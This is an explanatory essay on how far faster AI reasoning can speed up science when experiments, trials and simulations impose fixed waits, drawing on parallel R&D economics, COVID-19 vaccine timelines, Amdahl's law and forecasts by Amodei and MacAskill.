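
### Paying for several attempts at once

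The economist Richard Nelson gave the classic analysis of parallel attempts in 1961, with an example that Scherer works through. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It then has a 40% chance of turning out to be a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish, and a 60% chance of being a poor one, which takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force builds n prototypes at once and finishes a good one if it has one. All of them are poor with probability 0.6^n, so on average

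duration = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n months

cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n million dollars

| Prototypes at once | Average duration | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 months | $90.0 million |
| 2 | 50.8 months | $88.0 million |
| 3 | 46.5 months | $90.8 million |
| 5 | 42.3 months | $103.9 million |
| 10 | 40.2 months | $150.3 million |

A second prototype saves seven months and also saves money, because it often keeps the air force from finishing a poor design. Each later prototype saves less time than the one before, and the project takes at least 40 months however many are built, because the aircraft can't be finished until a prototype has been built. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

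Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper option, in which the air force builds one prototype and builds another only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts in a row, the average cost falls to $80.4 million but the average duration rises to 65.7 months. Scherer also argues that delay should be valued at the benefit lost while waiting, so a more valuable result justifies more parallel attempts.

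An earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), recommended parallel attempts when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The American atomic bomb project met only the first two conditions but still paid for parallel attempts on a huge scale. In 1942 it backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and it took four of them into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so choosing one at the start would have been a gamble.

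If the quality of the attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Several rounds can do much better with the same number of attempts. Suppose researchers make 100 variants of a protein, keep the best, and make the next 100 from that one, for ten rounds in all. If the variants in each round are spread just as widely around their starting protein, the researchers gain about 25 standard deviations from 1,000 variants. Matching that in one round would take more than 10^130 variants. Directed evolution works in rounds for this reason, although real improvements eventually get harder to find.

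Running many attempts in parallel is worth more when a few results are far better than the rest. According to Scherer, the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of total profits in the samples researchers have studied. He simulated research as throwing darts at 100 hidden payoffs with a very uneven distribution. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the best of the 100 averaged about $335,000. When payoffs are this uneven, ten times as many attempts can make the best result several times better.

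Scherer's 100 throws also included about 36 that hit a payoff somebody had already found. Teams can avoid this waste by dividing up the options, but it gets worse if they all favour the same approach. Trammell considers this a serious problem for research by many copies of one AI model, because the copies have similar biases, although developers may be able to make them more varied.

### How companies tested COVID-19 vaccines in eleven months

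A new vaccine normally takes ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took about eleven months from design to US authorisation. The dates below come from *Perspectives on RNA Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19*, *From Bench to the Clinic* and *Shooting at a Moving Target*.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | Researchers settle the vaccine's genetic sequence |
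| 16 March | Phase 1 begins, with about 15 people at each of three doses |
| 29 May | Phase 2 begins, with 600 volunteers |
| Late July | Phase 3 begins, and eventually enrols 30,420 people at 99 centres |
| 18 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use |

*Vaccine Development against COVID-19* reports that Pfizer and BioNTech combined all three trial phases in one study, which began on 29 April. About 44,000 people took part in its final stage, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*. The FDA authorised their vaccine a week before Moderna's.

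Covid-19 vaccine companies saved time mostly by starting each step before the previous one had finished. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review of the American vaccine programme, found that companies overlapped or combined trial phases and ran some animal studies alongside human trials. Some also used data from earlier vaccines of the same type, so part of the necessary research was done before the pandemic began. But every company tested its vaccine on a small group before giving it to thousands of people.

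The programme also paid companies to start large-scale manufacturing during the trials. The government took on much of the risk that a vaccine would fail and its doses would be worthless. By the end of 2020, it had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. As in Nelson's example, it backed several candidates at once, six in all, using different technologies. Five had reached phase 3 by the end of January 2021, and two of those had authorisation.

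Money did less to speed up production. Companies waited four to twelve weeks for some supplies that had taken one week to arrive before the pandemic. By 31 January 2021 the two authorised manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses, well short of the programme's goal of 300 million.

Overlapping steps could not remove some of the waits in the final trials. Moderna's volunteers received their two doses 28 days apart, and Pfizer and BioNTech's received theirs 21 days apart. Researchers then had to wait for some of the volunteers to catch the virus. In Moderna's trial, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group fell ill, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, the numbers were 162 and 8. The trials needed so many volunteers in order to collect enough cases. With a tenth as many volunteers and the same infection rate, Moderna would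 have seen only about 20 cases by the same date, too few for a precise estimate of the vaccine's efficacy.

With more volunteers, Moderna's phase 3 trial would have recorded enough Covid-19 cases sooner, but it would still have had to follow volunteers for side effects for a median of two months. That follow-up and the 28 days between doses add up to about 13 weeks. The trial took about 21 weeks from its first volunteers to authorisation, so more money could have saved at most about eight weeks unless the regulator had accepted a shorter follow-up.

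The fast authorisation also meant that volunteers in the placebo groups could get the vaccine, so researchers could no longer compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same trial over the long term (*SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines*).

### Why sequencing the human genome was different

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* cites it as an example of intelligent people removing one bottleneck after another. The project was expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, but it took 13 years and cost $2.7 billion. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, they mapped it at least 5.5 times as fast in those two years as in the previous 11.

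This was mainly a gain in throughput. Laboratories can cut DNA into pieces and read them in any order, since no reading depends on the result of another. Twice as many machines can therefore read almost twice as much DNA in a month, whereas twice as many trial centres couldn't have brought Moderna's second dose forward. The project still had to wait for better machines, because spending its whole budget in the first year would have bought many of the slower ones.

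## Simulation and reasoning as substitutes for experiments

Researchers can sometimes work out a result from existing data or compute it, which saves the whole duration of the experiment. This isn't always possible. The Human Genome Project needed sequencing machines because nobody could work out a person's DNA by reasoning alone. How much AI could speed up science depends heavily on how often reasoning or simulation can replace an experiment.

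### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

In late 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, published *Thinkism* on his blog, The Technium. It responded to a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI learns within hours to design proteins, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly thought not much would happen on the day after such an AI appeared. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism".

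One of the three premises of Kelly's argument is that thinking can't supply measurements that nobody has made. He holds that no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

Another of Kelly's premises is that experiments on living things take what he calls calendar time, because nobody can speed up the metabolism of the cell they want to study. His last premise is that although a simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, people would still have to test the simulation against real cells, at the pace of real cells.

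He concludes that discoveries won't be instant, though he hopes AI will speed them up significantly. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, another post on The Technium, he repeats the points about missing data and living things but leaves out simulation.

Kelly is right that thought can't supply a missing measurement. It is much harder to know whether a given problem needs new measurements, and he asserts without argument that curing cancer and extending life do. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to his essay, lists inventions that arrived centuries after people had the means to make them. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but the first telescopes date from the early 1600s, and the ancient Romans could have built hot-air balloons. These cases show that people overlook what their knowledge makes possible. But a Roman who thought of the balloon would probably have had to build several before one flew,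 so they are weak evidence that thinking can replace testing.

*Think Twice* also describes a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels. They could do this because they had seen many portraits of him, and nobody could have picked out a stranger from those 42 pixels. Someone may need very little new data if they already have a lot of relevant data.

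### Six ways to wait less

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer much of Kelly's argument, though they don't mention him. They list six ways to reduce the time an AI would spend waiting for results.

| Way to wait less | Kelly's premise it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in old data | Missing data | Somebody has already collected the right data |
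| Find a faster test | Calendar time | The fast test is about as reliable as the slow one |
| Run many weak tests at once | Calendar time | The tests don't all fail for the same reason |
| Combine several tests in one | Calendar time | Someone can untangle the results |
| Build a device that experiments faster | Calendar time | Someone can build it soon enough |
| Make a design that works whichever theory is true | Missing data | There are few enough possibilities to cover |

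Scientists already use faster tests, such as GeneXpert, a DNA test for tuberculosis. They also combine tests. Geneticists, for example, disable thousands of genes in one flask of cells, a different gene in each cell, and use sequencing to find out which cells survived. Combining tests saves the most time when the experiment is slow. If a three-year mouse study stores tissue from every age, researchers can later use that tissue to answer new questions without waiting another three years.

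The faster experimental devices are more speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a bacterium that could make every drug an AI chose to try, or one that took instructions by radio. Biologists can already switch genes in some bacteria on and off with light. The cells then take minutes to make a protein, which is much faster than ordering it from a laboratory. But somebody would first have to engineer the bacterium, which involves cloning DNA and growing cells.

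### Relativity, satellite clocks and space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of an answer in old data is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicts that the sun bends passing starlight. Astronomers first measured this bending during the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could accept the theory before then, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Each century, the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. Einstein's theory gave this figure without any adjustable numbers.

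The example counts against Kelly's premise about missing data, since the observations were decades old when Einstein explained them. But similar reasoning from similar data had already gone wrong. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred an unknown planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune very near where he had calculated. In 1859 he proposed another unknown planet to explain Mercury's orbit, and astronomers searched for it for decades without success. Both inferences fitted the data of their time, and astronomers had to look through telescopes to find out which was right.

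Yudkowsky and Soares say that general relativity was first tested on new data after eight years. Einstein only finished the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. The eight years seem to start from 1911, when he published an early prediction of how much the sun bends starlight, which was half the correct value. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure the bending in 1912, and war and cloud spoiled others in 1914. Successful measurements would probably have contradicted his prediction. Einstein corrected it by improving his theory, so the episode does show how much reasoning can achieve without new data. But for about half of those eight years, there was no correct prediction to test.

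The GPS satellite clocks are an example of a design that works whether or not a prediction is correct. Relativity makes a clock in a GPS orbit gain about 38 microseconds a day, enough to cause position errors of about 11 kilometres after one day. Not everyone involved was sure of this in 1977, so engineers gave a prototype satellite a correction they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock gained almost exactly the predicted amount, and switched it on. The design let them launch before the question was settled, but they still settled it by measuring the clock in orbit.

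Yudkowsky and Soares note that because each space probe launch is so expensive, engineers prepare very carefully and fit general-purpose instruments that they can use for experiments they think of later. One flight can then replace several, but the probe doesn't arrive any sooner. New Horizons took nine and a half years to reach Pluto, and until it arrived nobody could have said what the surface looked like.

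### When a simulation saves time

None of the six methods addresses Kelly's premise that people have to check a simulation at the pace of the thing it models. *Think Twice* responds to that premise by arguing that people need physical experiments to verify a model, but can then reuse the verified parts at computer speed.

This makes checking an investment. Suppose it takes V months to check a model. Each question then takes s months to answer by simulation, compared with T months by experiment. If the questions come one after another, simulation has saved time after n questions when

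n > V / (T − s)

If a model takes two years to check and then produces in a day a result that would take three months by experiment, it starts to save time at the ninth question, because eight experiments in a row also take two years. This assumes that all nine questions resemble the cases used to check the model. A question about something quite different needs new checks, and Kelly's premise applies again.

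A simulation can replace an experiment if researchers know the rules that govern the system or have enough data to learn a good approximation of them. The simulation also has to finish sooner than the experiment would, and its errors have to be too small to change the decision that depends on the result.

Car crashes meet these conditions well. Engineers know how steel bends and tears because they can measure it on small samples. Their software divides the car into pieces a few millimetres across and calculates the forces on each piece at each time step. A step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross one piece, about a microsecond for 5 millimetres of steel. A crash lasts about a tenth of a second, so the simulation needs about 100,000 steps, which a computer cluster can typically finish overnight.

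Building and crashing a prototype car takes far longer than simulating the crash. Suppose a design needs ten rounds of changes, each prototype takes three months, and each simulation runs overnight. Testing only with real cars would take two and a half years. Ten simulations followed by one real crash would take a little over three months, though the engineers would need another round if the crash went badly. Carmakers still crash real cars, partly because regulators require it and partly to keep checking the simulations.

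Robots can learn in simulation too, even when the simulation is inaccurate. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years' worth of simulated practice, which many computers produced in months. Because the engineers could not model friction and the flexing of the fingers exactly, they varied these properties at random so that the controller learned to cope with almost any values the real hand might have. This extends the idea behind the satellite's two clock settings to a huge number of possibilities. It worked only partly, as the real hand succeeded one time in five on the hardest scrambles.

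### Why molecular simulation is slow

Physicists know the rules for molecules better than engineers know those for cars, but simulating molecules takes far longer. In *molecular dynamics*, a computer calculates the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. *ILVES*, which presents a faster way to do part of this calculation, notes that a reliable simulation needs at least five steps for each vibration of the molecule. The fastest vibrations, those of hydrogen atoms, take about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Steps are therefore usually about two femtoseconds long, as *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* confirms.

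Many events that interest biologists, such as a protein folding or changing shape, take microseconds to milliseconds or longer. Simulating one millisecond takes 500 billion steps, five million times as many as simulating the car crash.

*Characterizing Machine Learning Force Fields as Emerging Molecular Dynamics Workloads* (2026) cites a speed of 687 simulated nanoseconds per day for a system of 82,000 atoms. At that speed, simulating a millisecond takes four years and simulating a full second takes about 4,000. Anton 3, a supercomputer built only for molecular dynamics, is much faster. It simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day (Shaw and Moraes, *Anton 3*, 2021), so it would need ten days for a millisecond and 27 years for a second.

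Even Anton 3 therefore runs almost a billion times slower than the molecules themselves. Researchers use such simulations mainly to see where every atom is, which few experiments can show. A simulation saves time only when the laboratory work around an experiment would take longer.

Each step starts from the positions that the last one produced, so the steps have to run one after another. A bigger computer can handle more atoms, but a given protein has a fixed number of them. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), a paper on a widely used simulation program, therefore describes cutting the time per step as the main way to go faster.

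Researchers can also run many copies of a simulation at once. Suppose a molecule changes shape suddenly, at random, once per millisecond on average. A thousand copies that each simulate one microsecond have a 63% chance of catching at least one change. At 687 simulated nanoseconds a day, this takes a day and a half, while a single copy would take four years to simulate a millisecond. The method fails if the change has to go through a series of stages that together take longer than a microsecond, because no copy runs long enough to reach the end.

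### Protein structures learned from measurements

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, avoids all these steps. It learned from known proteins which amino acid sequences go with which shapes, and it can predict a new shape in seconds or minutes without following the atoms as the protein folds.

The known protein shapes came from laboratories. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) attributes AlphaFold's success as much to decades of measurements and data sharing as to better algorithms. The Protein Data Bank, which collects the measured structures, opened in 1971, and AlphaFold's breakthrough came in 2020. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that the data took 100,000 years of doctoral students' work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that AlphaFold did a billion years of such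 work in one year. That figure is about five years multiplied by some 200 million predicted proteins. Nobody would have measured most of those proteins otherwise, so it is a poor measure of how much sooner science got the structures it needed.

AlphaFold supports Kelly's point about missing data, because thought alone had not produced reliable predictions before the measurements existed, but it counts against his point about checking. In a 2020 competition, teams predicted dozens of protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and AlphaFold's predictions were often about as accurate as the measurements. The check took only months because the laboratories had already done the slow work. Anyone with old results that a model hasn't seen can test it in the same way, even if the original experiments took decades.

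AlphaFold also reveals less than a full simulation would. Griffié and colleagues point out that it predicts a protein's final folded structure but not the route or speed of folding, and that it doesn't explain how proteins misfold in disease. Researchers have no collection of measured folding routes comparable to the Protein Data Bank, so a model of the folding process has much less data to learn from.

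Simulations can fill part of that gap. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a model on measured structures and a large amount of molecular dynamics. The model samples a molecule's possible shapes orders of magnitude faster than molecular dynamics does. Here too, the slow simulations were done up front, and later users don't have to repeat them.

The model's energies differ from those of molecular dynamics by about 1 kilocalorie per mole. At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio between two shapes by a factor of

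e^(1/0.59) ≈ 5

since 0.59 kilocalories per mole is the gas constant times the temperature. If the same error applied to a drug's grip on its target, the model could tell a drug that binds a thousand times more tightly from a weak one, but it couldn't choose between two drugs that differ twofold. And Gastegger and colleagues compare the model with molecular dynamics, which has errors of its own, so its distance from reality could be larger.

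### A simulated cell that runs slower than a real one

Kelly treated simulating a whole cell as something for the future. In March 2026, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the complete life cycle of a bacterium that biologists had stripped down to fewer than 500 genes (*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*). Across repeated runs, the simulated cell's average division time was within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. The model also reproduced other measurements, such as the number of ribosomes.

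Each run took six days on two graphics processors, so the simulation was about 80 times slower than the cell. The team had already simplified the model a lot by averaging over the movements of molecules instead of following atoms. A human cell has tens of thousands of times the volume of the simulated cell and takes about 14 times as long to divide. If computing time grew in proportion to both, simulating one human cell division would take thousands of years on the same equipment.

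The agreement with experiment is impressive, but it isn't a pure prediction, because the team used images of real cells to constrain the simulated growth and repeatedly refined the model against experimental results. A harder test would be to change several genes in the simulation, predict how the cell's growth would change, and then build that cell. If the model passed such tests, biologists could use it to decide which cells were worth building. Zan Luthey-Schulten, who led the project, says one simulation can already give the results of hundreds of experiments, because it tracks every part of the cell together. A six-day simulation could therefore be quicker than running a separate laboratory experiment for each question.

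### Chaos

Some systems defeat simulation even when the rules are known and the computer is fast enough. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting conditions grows exponentially. If the error doubles every τ days, starts at size e and ruins the forecast when it reaches size E, then the forecast is useful for

time = τ × log₂(E/e)

If weather errors double every two days and the initial error is a hundredth of what would ruin the forecast, the forecast stays useful for about 13 days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately adds less than a week, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days. These figures are too optimistic for the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. Meteorologists usually put the practical limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at around two weeks.

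A faster computer makes a weather calculation more exact, but it can't recover details of the atmosphere that nobody measured. AI weather models have the same limit. They run much faster than older forecasting programs and are now very good at short-term forecasts, but Duraisamy notes that they also rest on more than 50 years of work on simulators and measurements. Neither kind of model can predict the weather on a particular day next year, so people will have to wait to find out.

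Researchers often need only an average, which a simulation can give even when the system is chaotic. Atoms move chaotically in molecular dynamics, so two runs that start almost identically soon differ completely, but both can still give the right proportion of time that a protein spends in each shape. Engineers can likewise calculate the average drag on a wing without predicting each swirl of air behind it. Some chaotic systems also change so slowly that the limit on prediction has no practical effect. The orbits of the planets are chaotic over many millions of years, but astronomers can still predict eclipses centuries ahead.

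### What AI protein design has saved

The 2008 scenario that Kelly dismissed began with an AI that designed proteins in hours and received them in two days. By 2026 AI could do most of the design work in 24 to 48 hours. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes the company's models running specialised protein-design programs, with almost no human help, to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many medicines do. A human specialist would have needed weeks or months per target. Laboratories then made and tested the designs, which Anthropic says still takes weeks.

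In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported binding to all five targets tested. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), adds that GPT-6.2 designed the protein shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates. *ProteoCraft* (2026) describes another automated design system, whose best result was on PD-L1, a common target of cancer drugs.

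The last column of the table assumes that each design has the same independent chance h of binding. The number of designs needed for a 95% chance that at least one binds is then ln 0.05 / ln(1 − h), rounded up.

| Project | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share | Designs needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% | 26 |
| Anthropic, 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% | 10 |
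| *ProteoCraft*, PD-L1 only | 35 | 29 | 82.9% | 2 |

The projects used different targets and tests, so the shares can't be used to rank the systems. Even within Anthropic's project, the share ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. None of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to bind, and for such a target 26 designs would be far too few. OpenAI's share was also lower than the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, one of the specialised programs.

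A higher success rate mostly saves money. A laboratory can test 26 designs at once in about the same time as two, so raising the rate from 11% to 83% would hardly shorten a round. Faster design and fewer rounds save time. If design took a specialist six weeks and testing took four, reducing design to two days would cut the total from ten weeks to a little over four. Further rounds are unnecessary when the first designs are good enough to use. Protein engineers often need several rounds of directed evolution to improve a weak binder. *ProteoCraft* skipped those rounds, and six of its 35 designs for PD-L1 bound tightly enough to meet a common standard for high affinity.

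Other molecules still took several rounds. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind to a target, and received laboratory results after each round.

| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myoglobin, a muscle protein | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Thrombin, a blood-clotting protein | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |

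All 167 of the first designs for thrombin failed because the end pieces used for copying the strands stuck to the middle. For myoglobin, the share fell in the second round because extra tests removed strands that stuck to the laboratory material instead of the protein. A program that predicts how such strands fold can catch some misfolded designs, but it contains no information about the target protein. The agents reasoned well from each result, but they still needed the results. An AI that had learned from these failures might need only two rounds next time, with old data again replacing a new experiment.

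### Predicting which drugs will fail

An aptamer that binds its target is still far from being a medicine. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a model that predicted trial outcomes could be very valuable, but it would save less time than one might expect.

Suppose 100 drugs are ready for trials and ten of them work. A model selects 80% of the good drugs and rejects 80% of the bad ones. Eight good drugs and 18 bad ones then go into trials, which raises the share that work from 10% to 31%. The company runs 26 trials instead of 100 but loses two good drugs. Each of the eight remaining good drugs still takes as long to test as before, because a 31% chance of working isn't enough for a regulator or a patient.

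The model would save years for a company that could afford only one trial at a time, since the company would usually find a good drug after fewer failures, but a company that could afford to test all 100 drugs at once would save a lot of money and hardly any time. To replace a trial, the model would have to be accurate enough that people would take the drug based on its prediction alone. Showing that it was that accurate would take many completed trials of similar drugs, which don't exist yet for a kind of drug that nobody has tried in people.

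## How the remaining fixed time limits the gain from more compute and money

A model that predicts which drugs will work does not shorten each trial, so the time it saves depends on how much of a project consists of trials. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about computers with many processors. His argument, now known as Amdahl's law, gives the largest speedup possible from improving one part of a task.

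### Amdahl's law

Suppose a ten-year research project consists of six years of thinking (reading, planning, designing and analysing) and four years of waiting for cells to grow, patients to respond and equipment to arrive. The six years exclude any thinking that people do during a wait, because it doesn't lengthen the project. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the six years to about two days. The waits would still take four years, so the whole project would go only about 2.5 times faster.

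More generally, let p be the share of the time that goes on thinking and s the factor by which thinking gets faster. If the old duration is 1, the new one is (1 − p) for the waits plus p/s for the thinking, which gives

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p).

| Speed of thinking | Duration of the project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 10 years | 1 |
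| 2 times faster | 7 years | 1.43 |
| 10 times | 4.6 years | 2.17 |
| 100 times | 4.06 years | 2.46 |
| 1,000 times | 4.006 years | 2.50 |
| Instant | 4 years | 2.50 |

The first tenfold increase saves 5.4 years, and all further increases together save at most another seven months. A laboratory that already had the AI from the first increase would also save about seven months by cutting its waits by 15%.

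The law assumes that faster thinking doesn't shorten the waits, but better thinking can eliminate some of them. If the project consists of ten rounds, each with about seven months of thinking and five of waiting, an AI that thought instantly and chose its experiments well enough to need only five rounds would finish in about two years instead of ten, a speedup of five. Faster thinking alone could give a speedup of at most 2.5, and any further gain depends on how few rounds can settle the question.

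### A larger project in the same time

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people who get a bigger computer seldom run the same job sooner. They run a bigger job, and the part that has to happen in sequence usually stays about as long as it was. If a computer with N processors spends a share w of its time on the sequential part and the rest on work that all the processors share, then compared with a single processor it does

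w + (1 − w) × N

times as much work in the same sequential time plus shared time. With w at 40% and a thousand processors, that is about 600 times as much. Amdahl's law fixes the job and asks how much sooner it ends, while Gustafson's fixes the duration and asks how much more gets done.

In medicine, Gustafson's reply applies well if progress is measured by the number of cures. With a thousand times the budget, a foundation that now pays for one ten-year project could pay for a thousand, each on a different disease, and finish them all in ten years. If thinking were instant, it would finish them in four years. But a patient with three years to live would still die before the cure for her disease was ready.

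A larger budget can bring a particular cure sooner if nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose each approach takes four years and has a 20% chance of success. If the approaches fail for different reasons, trying them one after another takes 20 years on average, whereas trying 20 at once gives a 99% chance of a cure after four years. No budget can bring the cure in less than four years.

The projects must also be able to run at the same time. A disease with 5,000 patients worldwide has too few for fifty trials of 400 patients each, and some projects depend on the results of others.

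### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei expects millions of copies of a powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years' progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. He reasons that experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers have to repeat the cycle some irreducible number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Many cycles can run in parallel, but the first results still arrive after a delay. If nothing useful came out for two years and progress then ran at 125 times today's pace, there would be 1,000 years of progress in ten years but none in the first.

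Amodei bases his case for a large acceleration on the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of them are tools, such as CRISPR, genome sequencing and better microscopes. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He points out that the same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than a long random search. If 50 discoveries fell at random among 10,000 able researchers, the chance that anyone made two would be only about 12%. But people who make repeated discoveries may also have better-equipped laboratories and more students, which copies of an AI wouldn't automatically get.

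Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He says people had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This overstates what they knew at first. In 1987 Japanese researchers had found only some odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2005 others reported that the pieces between the repeats matched viruses, which they could see because laboratories had by then sequenced enough viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria. The decisive experiments probably took months each, so most of the 25-year wait was avoidable, though even a genius in 1987 would have had to collect a lot of data first.

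His next reason is that successful projects are often small ones that few people believed in, so ingenuity seems to matter more than concentrated resources. Sequencing is an exception on his list, because it became cheap only after governments and companies spent billions of dollars on it.

The timing depends most on the premise that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of each other. Amodei accepts that some depend on earlier ones. His list includes CRISPR, which depended on sequencing, and cell therapies that depended on earlier ways of putting genes into cells. Nobody seems to have measured the longest chain of dependent discoveries in a century of biology.

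Suppose a century of progress depends on a chain of ten links, and 50 years of progress on five. Achieving 50 years of progress in ten years then leaves two years for each link, which seems manageable. Achieving 100 years in five leaves six months, which is hard if a link includes an animal study or a new instrument. The lower end of Amodei's forecast is therefore much easier to defend than the upper end. He also has good reason to doubt that a century of progress could happen in one year, because that leaves about five weeks for each link, and growing one edited cell line and waiting for one mouse pregnancy would take that long or slightly longer.

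Clinical trials have to fit into the same years. Amodei expects a drug that works very well could get through them in about a year, and that a few tries per treatment would be enough. He says the COVID-19 vaccines, approved in nine months, arguably should have taken about two months. Nine months is roughly the time from Moderna's first volunteer to authorisation. Two months after that first volunteer was mid-May 2020, before phase 2 began, when only the small phase 1 groups had received the vaccine. A regulator could have accepted the risk of authorising it then, but would have known much less about it.

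A year is also too short for treatments whose benefits appear slowly. Amodei himself notes that if AI doubled the human lifespan within five to ten years, people might not know it yet.

### Progress in fields that depend on experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar forecast for technology as a whole. They think AI will probably drive a century's worth of progress in less than a decade. They start from a standard equation in the economics of growth:

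growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 / A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 68%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Dividing by A^2.4 means that each advance makes the next one harder.

With these numbers, research effort must grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative forecast is that it will grow ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. By the equation, that growth would produce more than 300 years of progress.

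They accept that experiments in sequence, human trials and a lack of equipment would make the true figure lower. In a footnote they try a different equation, for which they thank Trammell:

growth rate of technology = b × ln S

In this equation, every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate, much as in the logarithmic rule for rounds of experiments. The constants are chosen so that a small increase in effort helps as much today as it does in the first equation. Ten million times the effort then raises productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, or 13 times today's rate. In the first equation, the same increase would make progress about 178,000 times as fast, before ideas became harder to find.

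A thirteenfold acceleration would still produce a century of progress in under eight years. But the second equation doesn't allow for ideas getting harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their case is no longer clear under it. Because the two equations match for small changes from today's level of effort, ordinary experience is little help in choosing between them.

They also argue that fields that depend on experiments could still advance dramatically, because an enormous amount of extra thought would go into them. AlphaFold's use of old measurements supports this, at least where such measurements exist. Another reason they give for optimism is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't hold back the rest. Medicine and particle physics could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced enough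 for a century's progress in total.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, disputes this kind of average. If one field becomes 20 times faster and an equally important one doesn't change, the ordinary average is 10.5, but the harmonic average, which gives more weight to the slow field, is only 1.9. The harmonic average fits better when people need both fields at once. Health is an example. Jones notes that failure of any one organ system can kill, and a cure for cancer doesn't help somebody with heart failure. The ordinary average is better for estimating how much people will have discovered.

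### Jones's model of research tasks

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, also applies the idea within a single research field. He divides research into many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and asks how much progress a fixed budget can buy. That depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks limit the others.

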